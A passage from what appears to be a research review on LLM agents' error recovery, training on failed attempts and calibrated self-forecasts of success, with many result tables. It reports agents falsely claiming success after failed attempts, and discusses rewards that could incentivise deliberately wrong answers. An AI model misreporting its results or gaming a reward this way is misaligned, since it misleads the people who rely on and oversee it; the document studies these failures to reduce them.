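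Agents also recovered from an error more often if they had already recovered from one of the same type in that attempt. They recovered from 76.0% of such errors, compared with 47.5% when the earlier error was of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked. The difference may also arise because some types of error are easy to recover from, so an agent that recovers from one is likely to recover from another of the same type.

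An outside monitor can predict some of the errors an agent won't repair. A predictor trained on the agent's last five steps up to the error, together with records of past recoveries, identified 59% to 75% of the errors that would go unrepaired, depending on the agent. A language model that was simply asked to make the prediction from the same steps identified 44% to 57%. A developer could use such a warning to step in before the agent wastes more effort.

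### Learning to recover by making mistakes

Reinforcement learning lets an agent practise in situations that its own mistakes create. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested whether this improves recovery. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming tasks and on FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid of ice without falling into a hole. They then put the original and trained models in identical situations and compared their next actions. They created error situations by forcing a wrong action on the previous step.

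| Measure | Programming | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situations where the trained model acted better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Error situations where the trained model acted better | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Tasks the original model completed after an error | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Tasks the trained model completed after an error | 38.5% | 51.3% |

Training made the model better at recovering from mistakes but no better at choosing actions in ordinary situations. The reward came from the outcome of the task, so the model learned to recover without an expert's examples.

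This improvement has a drawback when turns are limited or mistakes are permanent. The trained model's advantage shrank when it had few turns, and on some tasks it did worse than the original model. An agent that is better at repairing mistakes than at avoiding them is also a poor choice for work such as bank transfers, where mistakes may be impossible to undo.

Li and Cai found less benefit from ordinary reinforcement learning, which reduced the number of errors Qwen3-8B made but left its recovery rate almost unchanged. The two results may be compatible. If training removes the errors that are easiest to repair, the remaining ones are harder, so the recovery rate can stay the same even though the agent has become better at recovering. Comparing models on the same errors avoids this problem.

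### When the record of an error causes harm

A failed action and its error message stay in the agent's context, even if the action changed nothing in the environment. In the ALFWorld experiments, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of attempts with no failed actions, but in 6.7% of attempts where failed actions and their error messages filled at least 40% of the context. Hard tasks could explain much of this gap, because they cause both errors and failure.

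Wang and colleagues paused agents' attempts partway through and inserted failed actions with their error messages, leaving the environment and the number of remaining actions unchanged. One inserted failure lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8 points. Neutral text of the same length also lowered the success rate, but the failures lowered it by 1.9 to 3.8 points more.

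Deleting one real failure from the context raised the success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. These gains partly reflect a shorter context. The attempts with two failures to delete were a different group from those with one, so the larger gain doesn't mean the second deletion helped more than the first.

The experiment doesn't show why records of failure do harm. One possibility is that the agent saw few such records in training. Another is a reversed form of self-delusion, in which a model that has learned to continue all kinds of text may treat the failures as evidence that it is continuing the work of a weak agent, and so act like one.

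Error messages can also help an agent by explaining what went wrong, so deleting every failure could lead the agent to repeat its mistakes. Wang and colleagues instead tried to prevent errors by rewarding the agent both for completing the task and for the share of its tool calls that ran correctly. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B's success rate was 41.2% with this method and 31.2% when it was rewarded only for completing the task.

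### Teaching agents to repair errors they know about

Developers can also create examples that begin with a failure. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-9B on command-line tasks and saved the machine's state after each failed attempt. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then took over from that state. It was told that the attempt had failed but not which tests had failed, so it had to find the fault itself. The researchers kept about 10,000 recoveries that passed the tests and other quality checks, and fine-tuned on 6,000 of them.

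This resembles DAgger, because the stronger model shows what to do in situations that the weaker one reached. Each example includes the failed attempt as context, but the loss covers only the stronger model's continuation, so the agent learns to respond to its mistakes without learning to repeat them.

The researchers followed this with reinforcement learning. Whenever the agent failed a task, they could save the resulting state and later have the agent try 16 separate times to recover from it. The table shows success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks.

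| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 20.2% |
| Recovery demonstrations | 25.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 28.0% |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning that includes recovery | 34.8% |

In both stages of recovery training, the prompt told the agent that its previous attempt had failed. The agent therefore learned to diagnose and repair failures it already knew about, but got little practice in noticing them on its own.

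Some of the benefit carried over to ordinary attempts, where no message pointed out an error. For all five types of error the researchers examined, the agent recovered more often than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. One type was failing to detect a fault through testing, so the agent may also have become better at noticing errors, though the researchers didn't measure this separately. Its recovery rates were still no higher than 32%, except for errors in using commands.

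In *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also train agents to respond to errors that are pointed out to them. When an agent makes a wrong tool call during reinforcement learning, the system adds an error message and has the agent try again several times. If the call is valid but wrong, a separate model that can see the correct call writes a message describing the fault without giving the answer.

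For Qwen3-8B, the method raised the recovery rate by 5.7 percentage points and overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75% on a multi-turn tool-use benchmark. But the agent probably learned how to repair errors, not how to notice them. Real tools often accept a valid but wrong request without returning an error. For example, if an agent books a flight for the wrong day, the airline's system will confirm the booking.

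The gains may also depend on the setting. When Li and Cai used this method to train agents on other data, the average score rose from 39.6 to 42.0 for the 8-billion-parameter model but fell from 33.2 to 32.0 for the 4-billion-parameter model.

### Teaching agents to notice errors

To practise noticing its mistakes, an agent needs examples in which no outside signal flags them. In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a stronger model watched a small agent at work. Whenever the agent made a mistake, the stronger model wrote a reflection in the agent's voice that explained the mistake and gave a better action. In one example, the agent chose a green bath brush when the customer had asked for beige. In the next step of the training data, the agent notes the mismatch and selects beige.

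The small agent learns to write such reflections itself. The loss leaves out the wrong steps, so the agent doesn't learn to choose green first. This addresses a problem Qin and colleagues found, where models learned to copy their teacher's mistakes along with the corrections.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on half of their expert demonstrations plus 708 trajectories with reflections. Its average reward across three simulated environments was 0.672, compared with 0.636 for a model trained on all the expert demonstrations and no reflections. Two other models improved by only 0.006 and 0.013. Leaving the wrong steps in the loss reduced the first model's average slightly, to 0.665.

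This method directly trains the agent to notice mistakes, but Chen and colleagues measured only rewards. The agent may have become better at noticing mistakes, or it may have learned from the stronger model's corrections to choose better actions.

Li and Cai's method, ReflectPO, also trains agents to correct errors unprompted. It looks for points where attempts at the same task diverged and had different results, or where an agent got stuck in a loop. A stronger model writes a hint about what to reconsider, and the agent continues from that point with the hint in its context. ReflectPO removes the hint before updating the agent, so the agent learns to make the same correction unaided.

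Removing a hint can leave the agent imitating a decision without seeing the reason for it. Su and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their instructions in the prompt. The agent could learn to recognise a loop because the loop is visible in its own history, but a hint that comes from comparing attempts may rely on something the agent could not have known. Hints from comparisons still raised scores slightly more than hints about loops, so any such harm did not cancel the benefit.

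With both kinds of hint, Qwen3-8B's average score reached 45.4, compared with 41.3 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Nearly half of that gain came from a better way of assigning credit to individual actions, which involved no practice in recovery. The share of wrong steps that the agent repaired also rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it still left most of them unrepaired.

In one of the successful recoveries, the agent did notice its own mistake. A user wanted a spending limit worth 20,000 yuan, and the agent set it to 20,000 without converting to dollars. The tool returned no error. In its next reasoning step, the agent realised that the limit was in the wrong currency and changed it to 2,857.14.

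### Recoveries that always succeed

The demonstrations in *ReTerm* and those with written reflections include only attempts that eventually succeeded. Suppose an agent fails 100 tasks and a stronger model can rescue 30 of them. The training set will contain those 30 rescues and none of the other 70, so in every example it was right to keep trying. An agent trained on them may become better at repairing its work but less willing to give up when repair is impossible.

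ReTerm's reinforcement learning includes failed recoveries and makes the actions in them less likely. But it rewards only completed tasks, so it doesn't teach the agent when to stop trying to recover.

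## Does adding failed attempts to the training data help?

Training on failed attempts can make an agent more or less successful, depending on how developers use the failures, which agent produced them and how many successes are available. Most experiments on this question measured only task success or reward, so they don't show whether training on failures helps an agent predict when it will fail.

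### Six ways to use one failed attempt

Suppose a customer asks for a white T-shirt under $40. The agent (1) searches for white T-shirts, (2) finds that everything on the first page is too expensive and moves to the next page, (3) opens a $30 black T-shirt and (4) buys it. The attempt fails because the colour is wrong. The table shows what a developer could do with this failed attempt.

| Method | Training example |
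|---|---|
| Unmarked training | All four actions, as a response to the original request. |
| Labelling | All four actions, but the request now asks for an incorrect solution. When using the agent, the developer always asks for a correct one. |
| Step masking | Actions 1 and 2. The model still sees actions 3 and 4, but they don't count towards the loss. |
| Keeping useful actions | The developer restarts a smaller agent from the second page. If it buys a suitable shirt, the example is actions 1 and 2 followed by the smaller agent's purchase. |
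| Preference pair | This attempt and a successful one at the same request. Training makes the success more probable relative to the failure. |
| Relabelling | All four actions, as a successful response to a request for a black T-shirt under $40. |

### Failures with and without a label

A weaker model can learn a lot from a strong model's failed attempts. Slinko and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model on a stronger model's attempts to fix bugs. The original model fixed 7.0% of the bugs in a standard test. Training it on 5,000 failed attempts raised this to 27.7%, and training it instead on 5,000 successful ones raised it to 30.9%. The failed attempts thus gave 87% of the improvement that the successful ones did, probably because they still showed how to search code, run tests and use tools. When the researchers examined 20 failed attempts by hand, they classed at most 24%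 of the steps as mistakes.

Training on both successful and failed attempts gave 28.5%, worse than training on only the successes. The extra examples of good tool use did not make up for the extra mistakes.

Labels marking each attempt as a success or failure are meant to let a model learn from failures without copying them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced this method as *negative-aware training* in *Learning From Failure*. They had GPT-3.5 attempt each of about 7,000 school mathematics problems three times, using a calculator. They then trained Llama 2 models on 2,000 or 5,000 of its successful attempts, with or without 10,000 of its failed ones.

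Two later studies compared their own methods with the same idea. Lan and colleagues tried it on GPT-4's attempts at WebShop and on mostly GPT-4 attempts at ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, tried it on GPT-3.5's attempts at tasks on WebArena's simulated websites. The table shows success rates or, for Wang and colleagues, average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

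| Study and test | Model trained | Successes only | With unmarked failures | With labelled failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2,000 successes | Llama 2 7B | 55.9% | 63.4% | 64.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, 5,000 successes | Llama 2 7B | 64.2% | 65.0% | 67.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, 5,000 successes | Llama 2 13B | 70.8% | 69.1% | 71.3% |
| Lan and colleagues, WebShop, 1,045 successes | Llama 3 8B | 39.6% | 39.6% | 40.4% |
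| Lan and colleagues, WebShop, 4,106 successes | Llama 3 8B | 46.4% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Lan and colleagues, ScienceWorld | Llama 3 8B | 61.0% | 53.0% | 54.0% |
| Ding, WebArena | Qwen2.5 7B | 17.8% | 13.9% | 14.5% |

Failures helped most when the model was small and had few successes to learn from. With 2,000 successes, adding 10,000 labelled failures improved the 7-billion-parameter model about as much as adding 3,000 more successes. But adding the failures also meant training on six times as many examples, so some of the 8.7-point gain may have come from the extra training. The labels added only 1.3 of those points.

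The quality of the failures also matters. When Wang and colleagues took the failures from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B instead of GPT-3.5, adding them with labels lowered accuracy by 3.2 points when the training data had 2,000 successes and by 6.2 points when it had 5,000. This is a problem for developers who want to train an agent on its own failures, since those contain mistakes it already makes and no skills from a better model.

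Labelling the failures did not fully stop the models from copying mistakes. The 7-billion-parameter model made faulty tool calls 3.6% of the time after training on 2,000 successes, 10.5% after adding unlabelled failures and 7.9% after adding labelled ones. It still solved more problems with the failures than without them, so Wang and colleagues conclude that it learned better reasoning along with some bad habits.

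### What the label teaches

Any label that separates successful attempts from failed ones seems to work, even if the label is wrong or meaningless. Wang and colleagues got an average accuracy of 63.6% when they labelled successes "correct" and failures "incorrect", 63.3% when they swapped the two words, and 64.0% when they used two random strings.

In theory, training on all attempts, labelled as successes or failures, leads to the same behaviour as training only on the successes. A model that learned perfectly from the labelled data and was then asked for a success would choose each action as often as it appeared in the successful attempts, which is also what success-only training aims for. Adding failures can improve the model's behaviour only because real models learn imperfectly, so what they learn from failed attempts also affects how they act when asked for a success.

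Labelling shares some faults with filtering. If the checker counts quitting as a failure, every example of quitting carries the failure label, and an agent that always receives the success label will learn not to quit.

### Removing the mistakes

A developer can label each step of an attempt instead of the whole attempt. In *step rejection fine-tuning*, Slinko and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet read each failed attempt and mark the harmful steps, which cost $660 for 5,000 attempts. They left those steps out of the loss but kept them in the context, so the model could still learn from any later repair.

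| Training data | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| 5,000 failures | 27.7% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failures with harmful steps masked | 29.7% |
| 5,000 successes | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures, with harmful steps masked in the failures | 32.2% |

With masking, adding the failures produced a small gain instead of a small loss. The 1.3-point improvement over successes alone is statistically significant across repeated test runs, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.3 points. But changing only the random seed used for training changed the result by 1.1 points on average. The model trained on both successes and failures also had twice as many training attempts, and the researchers didn't compare it with a model trained on 10,000 successes.

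The critic found only 28% of the harmful steps among 444 that the researchers had labelled by hand, and 40% of the steps it called harmful were not. Also masking the steps it flagged in successful attempts reduced the score from 32.2% to 29.4%. A better critic might improve the method, but the researchers measured only how many bugs the model fixed. Masking may also leave out something useful for noticing errors. The training data includes a mistake followed by more work, but the model learns to point out the mistake only if the original agent did.

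Lan and colleagues do without a critic by testing which of an expert's actions help. They take a failed attempt by GPT-4, restart a smaller agent from five points along it, and see from which points the smaller agent can finish the task. For example, if it fails from the beginning but succeeds from the second page of search results, they treat GPT-4's move to that page as useful and train on it. If it succeeds from one point but fails from the next, they infer that GPT-4 made a mistake in between, and look for a successful attempt that recovers from it.

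One attempt from each point is weak evidence. If GPT-4's actions made no difference and the smaller agent had a 30% chance of success from every point, it would still fail from the beginning and succeed from at least one of the five later points 58% of the time. To account for such luck, the researchers compared their method with ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning in which the agent made six attempts from the beginning of each task.

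An agent trained with the useful parts of failed attempts succeeded on 58.4% of WebShop tasks and 68.5% of ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 53.6% and 62.5% for rejection sampling. Adding failed attempts by the cheaper GPT-3.5 raised the WebShop result to 62.0%, although this version also used more attempts. The useful parts of failures therefore seem to help beyond what extra sampling provides.

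The trained agent also completed more shopping tasks by going to another page or returning to the search. Returning to the search means dropping a bad choice, so this is some evidence that the agent learned to change course. But every attempt in its training data ended with a successful purchase, so it had no examples of an agent concluding that the shop doesn't sell what the customer wants.

### Comparing a failure with a success

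Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, trained agents on pairs of attempts. They first trained Llama 2 7B to imitate expert successes. The agent then attempted each training task once, and the researchers paired each attempt that did worse than the expert's with the expert's attempt. They trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization, whose loss for each pair is:

*−log σ(β × (change for the success − change for the failure))*

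Each "change" is the logarithm of the factor by which the attempt's probability has changed since this stage of training began. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point.

The results below are average rewards out of 100. On the shopping and science tasks, agents earn partial credit for incomplete work.

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, new kinds of task | ALFWorld, new settings |
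|---|---|---|---|
| Expert successes | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| Expert successes and the agent's own successes | 63.6 | 54.3 | 66.4 |
| Expert successes, then pairs | 67.4 | 65.0 | 72.4 |

The failures helped here, most of all on unfamiliar science tasks. But when Song and colleagues repeated the process, rewards on WebShop and ScienceWorld rose for two rounds and then fell. On ALFWorld, the agent did worse after the second and third rounds than with imitation alone. The researchers attribute these declines to overfitting, because every round used the same tasks and expert attempts.

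The method also failed without good successful attempts to start from. Without expert examples, training on pairs of the agent's own attempts reduced its reward on WebShop from 17.9 to 12.5. Starting with rejection-sampling fine-tuning instead raised the reward to 48.4, and then training on pairs raised it to 51.2.

Other researchers have had mixed results with the same method. In Ding's experiments, it raised Qwen2.5 7B's success rate on WebArena from 17.8% to 21.0%. In Lan and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained with it succeeded on 42.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 46.4% for one trained on expert successes alone.

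None of these experiments tested the model's forecasts of its own success or failure, and the loss gives little reason to expect them to improve. The loss depends only on the difference between two attempts at the same task. The model can learn which attempt is better, but the pairs don't show whether it usually succeeds at that task or almost never does.

### Turning a failure into a success

Relabelling keeps the failed attempt and changes the goal. Ding gives the example of an agent that compares seven suppliers but picks one just above the customer's price limit. The comparison is still a good response to a different request. *AgentHER* first discards attempts with serious reasoning errors or invented observations. For each remaining attempt, one language model writes a new request that the attempt satisfies, and a second model must confirm the match.

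Ding collected 3,000 failures and 500 successes on WebArena, and the system found new goals for 2,144 of the failures. Human reviewers judged that 97% of a sample of the accepted goals were valid. With these failures added to its training data, Qwen2.5 7B completed 26.5% of new WebArena tasks, compared with 17.8% after training on successes alone. On ToolBench, a test of using online services, its success rate rose from 61.2% to 72.6%. Three other models showed similar gains.

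Accurate relabelling doesn't explain the whole improvement. When Ding paired the failed attempts with random requests instead, the model still completed 20.4% of the WebArena tasks, more than with successes alone. Preference training, which taught the model that each attempt fitted its new goal better than its original one, added another 2.5 percentage points.

Relabelling can also produce examples in which the agent's actions don't fit its new goal. In the T-shirt example, an agent that supposedly wants a black shirt begins by searching for white ones. A model trained on this example learns actions that the agent took in pursuit of another goal, which is a form of the problem that Eysenbach and colleagues identified. Ding's results suggest that the benefits of relabelling outweighed this harm on these tests.

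Relabelling may do more harm to an agent's ability to stop. If no supplier is below the price limit, the agent should tell the customer so. Relabelling the attempt as a success at an easier task removes a chance to teach the agent to give that answer. Ding measured only task success, so the experiments don't show whether this happens.

### Why 2,500 failures taught more than 8,100 successes

One result in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) seems to strongly favour training on failures. Qwen3 32B completed 16.1% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training on 2,500 failed attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2 at command-line tasks, compared with 15.4% after training on 8,100 successes by Claude Opus 4.6.

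The difference of 0.7 points is small enough to be chance, and the smaller Qwen3 8B did better with Claude's successes. The comparison also changes both the teacher and the outcome. Claude is much better at these tasks, but it worked in a way that was harder to learn from. It averaged 3.8 turns per task and often edited files without looking at them first. DeepSeek averaged 7.3 turns and checked its work more often.

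To measure this habit, the researchers calculated the share of a teacher's actions that followed a look at the relevant file or folder.

| Training data | Actions after a relevant look | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,100 Claude successes | 2.5% | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| About 8,100 Claude successes, with a prompt to inspect files first | 6.6% | not given | 19.5% |
| 8,100 DeepSeek successes | 13.4% | 10.5% | 20.6% |
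| 1,700 DeepSeek successes without error messages | not given | 7.9% | 19.1% |
| 2,500 DeepSeek failures | 14.1% | 3.5% | 16.1% |

A single change to Claude's prompt made its successes more useful for training than DeepSeek's failures. When DeepSeek was the only teacher, training on successes also worked better than training on failures, even with fewer successes than failures. This comparison isn't exact, though, because the 1,700 successes without error messages came from different tasks than the failures.

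The most likely explanation is that the failures taught the student to check before acting. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues left DeepSeek's checks out of the loss but kept their results in the context. The 32-billion-parameter student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. Some of that drop may come from training on fewer turns, but leaving out checks of relevant files did more harm than leaving out the same number of randomly chosen checks.

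An agent that checks its work is more likely to notice when something has gone wrong. But Yang and colleagues measured only task completion, so their results don't show whether the student models noticed more failures or just made fewer mistakes.

### Robots trained on successes and failures

Training on failures as well as successes gave "much worse performance" in *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024). In this study, people taught simulated robots by chatting with PaLM 2, which wrote the robots' code. Fine-tuning the model on 299 conversations that ended in success, plus reworded copies, raised its success rate on new tasks from 39.4% to 66.3%.

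The way the system chose its replies may explain part of this. The model learned to predict the whole rest of a conversation, including what the person would say. Before each reply, it generated eight continuations, and the system chose the one that finished in the fewest turns. This rule treated every finished conversation as a success, because the model was trained only on successful ones. That assumption would no longer hold if the training data included failures.

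Adding all the failures would also have meant that about 80% of the turns in the training data came from failed conversations. The original model succeeded in about 35% of conversations on the training tasks, and its failed conversations took five or six turns, while successful ones took two or three.

This system directly shows how success-only training can affect a forecast. The model could only predict conversations that ended in success, however poor its code was. These predictions helped it choose between replies, but couldn't be used to warn anyone that the robot was about to fail. Liang and colleagues measured how often users judged the task complete and how often they approved of a reply, but not whether the model could predict failure.

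Training only on successes has not worked well for some robots either. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed simulated tasks in which the obvious approach fails for a hidden reason, such as a lock that turns the opposite way from usual. They fine-tuned four robot-control models on successful attempts and tested them on 31 new versions of the tasks. The best model succeeded on its first attempt in five versions, and two other models succeeded in only two each.

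These low scores may have had causes other than the lack of failed attempts in the training data. The models had learned from successes on only two versions of each task, and on some tasks even the strongest general-purpose agents usually failed at first.

### Keeping failures in memory instead

An agent can also learn from a failure without any change to its weights, if the record of the failed attempt stays in its context. Xie and colleagues tested this by giving agents up to three attempts at the same task. After each failure, the system notified the agent and reset the scene. Some agents kept their full history, while others began each attempt without it.

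| Agent | First attempt | Within three attempts, no memory | Within three attempts, with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 45% | 62% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 58% | 79% |

Remembering failures helped much more than trying again without that memory. But the agents repeated the same task with the same hidden cause, so the results don't show whether a lesson from one task would help with another. The agents also relied on an evaluator to tell them when they had failed. In two tasks where the fault was hard to see, they claimed success in 85% of their failed attempts, so without the evaluator, many would have remembered those attempts as successes.

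This experiment measured false claims of success, which the other experiments on learning from failures did not. The researchers compared several systems that help GPT-6.1 Sol plan and remember. RPent keeps short factual records of failed attempts and makes the agent change a specific physical choice before trying again. LEAF-Lite, the researchers' own set of instructions, tells the agent to keep similar notes and to recheck every goal before finishing.

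| System | Success within three attempts | False claims of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 22% |
| RPent | 84.2% | 28% |
| LEAF-Lite | 90.0% | 14% |

With RPent, the agent succeeded more often but made false claims somewhat more often. Records of past failures can therefore improve an agent's next attempt without making it better at recognising failure. LEAF-Lite improved both, perhaps because it also required a final check, though it differed from RPent in other ways.

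A developer can read, correct or delete a stored lesson, which is hard to do with something a model has learned in training. But the lesson takes up space in the context, and the ALFWorld experiments found that records of failed actions can lower an agent's success rate.

### A training format that teaches an agent to predict failure

A label that asks for success doesn't train an agent to predict whether it will succeed, because the developer writes the label in the prompt and the loss covers only what the agent writes. When using the agent, the developer always supplies the success label, whether or not the agent can do the task. Every training attempt that followed that label succeeded, so the agent could even take the label as evidence that it will succeed.

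A model trained this way may still hold some information about failure. A developer could calculate the probability the model assigns to an attempt under each label, then use Bayes' theorem to combine these with the overall success rate. Suppose 35% of attempts succeed, and the model assigns a particular attempt twice the probability under the success label as under the failure label. With no other information about the attempt, its chance of success is (0.35 × 2) ÷ (0.35 × 2 + 0.65 × 1), or 52%. But the agent has not learned to do this calculation or report the result, and the developer would have to supply the success rate.

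To train a forecast, the outcome has to be something the agent writes. Its position determines what the agent learns:

- An outcome written before the first action trains the agent to predict whether it can do the task.
- An outcome written partway through trains it to notice that an attempt is going badly.
- An outcome written at the end trains it to judge finished work.

The failures have to stay in the data, because fine-tuning teaches an agent to predict outcomes at the frequencies in its training data. If an agent fixes a bug in three of eight attempts, training on all eight would teach it to forecast a 37.5% chance of success, but training on only the three successes would teach it to forecast 100%. Yeom and colleagues added the outcome after each finished mathematics solution, and the model got better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

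The attempts should also come from the agent itself, because failures by another model, such as GPT-3.5, show which tasks are hard for that model. A checker should label each attempt as a success or failure, since agents often report success after failing. Successes and failures should appear in the data as often as they really occur. Slinko and colleagues used equal numbers of each, although only 39% of the attempts in the original collection had succeeded. Outcome labels on their balanced set would teach a model to expect success about half the time.

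The developer can leave the failed actions out of the loss, as in step masking, and train only on the outcome that follows them. The agent then learns that those actions led to failure without learning to repeat them. To teach the agent to stop, the developer also needs examples in which it sees that it is likely to fail and then quits or asks for help, or a reward that makes doing so worthwhile.

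## Can agents be trained to state their chance of success correctly?

Training can bring a model's average confidence close to its success rate and teach it which tasks it is likely to fail. There is much less evidence that training can teach an agent to tell, partway through a task, that the current attempt is going wrong. All the methods that teach a model to state a probability compare its stated confidence with whether the attempt succeeded, so they need failed attempts.

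### Why honest forecasts earn the most

A common reward for a forecast is 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², which is one minus the Brier score. Here *c* is the agent's stated confidence, and *Y* is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is *p*, the average penalty is:

*p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = c² − 2pc + p = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)*

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when *c* equals *p*. A score that favours honest forecasts in this way is called a *proper scoring rule*.

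Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between *c* and *Y*, and the agent has a 30% chance of success. The average penalty is 0.42 if the agent says 30%, but only 0.30 if it says 0%. Training with this penalty teaches the agent to round its forecasts to 0% or 100%.

A proper scoring rule doesn't help if a filter has removed the failures. The penalty is then always (1 − *c*)², where *c* is the stated chance of success, so the model minimizes it by forecasting 100% for every task, just as it does in fine-tuning on successes alone. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it uses the model's failed attempts.

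### Rewarding the answer and the forecast together

If training rewards only the forecast, a model that is unsure of its answer could score better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. A model that states its true chance of success, *p*, receives an average penalty of *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero if the answer is certain to be wrong.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fix this by also rewarding correct answers. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives a reward of *Y* − (*c* − *Y*)², where *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the model's stated chance of being right. If the model states its true chance *p*, the average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.64 on average, one with a 50% chance earns 0.25, and a deliberately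 wrong one earns 0. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

They show that this works with only some proper scoring rules. With the logarithmic score, whose penalties have no limit, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, so a deliberately wrong answer would again do better.

The RLCR reward doesn't teach a model to decline to answer. Even an answer that is unlikely to be correct gets a slightly positive reward on average if the forecast is honest, so the developer has to decide separately what the system should do when confidence is low.

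Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table also shows average results on six other sets of questions.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other questions: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
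|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model rewarded only for right answers had a calibration error equal to its error rate on both sets of questions. A model that always gave 100% confidence would get the same result. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy, but calibration error remained substantial on unfamiliar questions.

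RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number, but most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip this analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model rewarded only for right answers lowered its error slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

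Stated confidence doesn't always capture everything a model could learn about its errors. In a separate experiment on mathematics, RLCR reached an AUROC of 0.67, while a second model trained only to judge answers reached 0.78. But running two models takes more compute, and the second model was worse than RLCR at judging answers to unfamiliar questions.

### Teaching a model to use low numbers

A model can't learn from confidence values it never samples. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of each confidence value roughly in proportion to how often the model samples it, so the probabilities of rare values change very slowly.

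During RLCR training, the model's calibration error fell but its AUROC did not rise. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and a checker marks each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence target for an answer is the average of its mark and the model's success rate on that question. If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the success rate is 40%, so the target is 70% for each right answer and 20% for each wrong one.

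The model learns to state its confidence from all the answers but learns reasoning only from the correct ones. A wrong solution stays in the context but doesn't count towards the loss, as in step masking.

| Training | Mathematics: calibration error | AUROC | Other questions: calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
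| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

CalibSFT alone made the model worse at telling right answers from wrong ones outside mathematics, even though its calibration improved. Following it with reinforcement learning worked best, and Wang and colleagues also found improvements with four other reinforcement-learning methods.

They prove that the targets are correct on average for each question, but individual targets can still be wrong. In the example, the targets average 40%, which matches the success rate, but a model that could identify every wrong answer should give 100% or 0%, not 70% or 20%. The researchers also train on equal numbers of examples for each confidence value, which changes how often successes and failures appear. The reinforcement learning that follows can correct both distortions because it scores the model's forecasts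 against real outcomes.

### Forecasting the outcome at every step

An agent needs forecasts while it can still change its approach. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct state after each action how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. The reward depended on how well each forecast matched the final outcome. Scoring whether each action was correct would have been harder, because several actions may be reasonable at the same point.

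In the first experiments, the model trained on recordings of the untrained agent's attempts in ALFWorld, WebShop and the TextWorld text adventure games. After training, the 10% of its forecasts that gave the highest chance of success came from successful attempts about 4.3 times as often as its forecasts overall.

| Environment | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | Using only step number and output length | After training, adjusted for those two |
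|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
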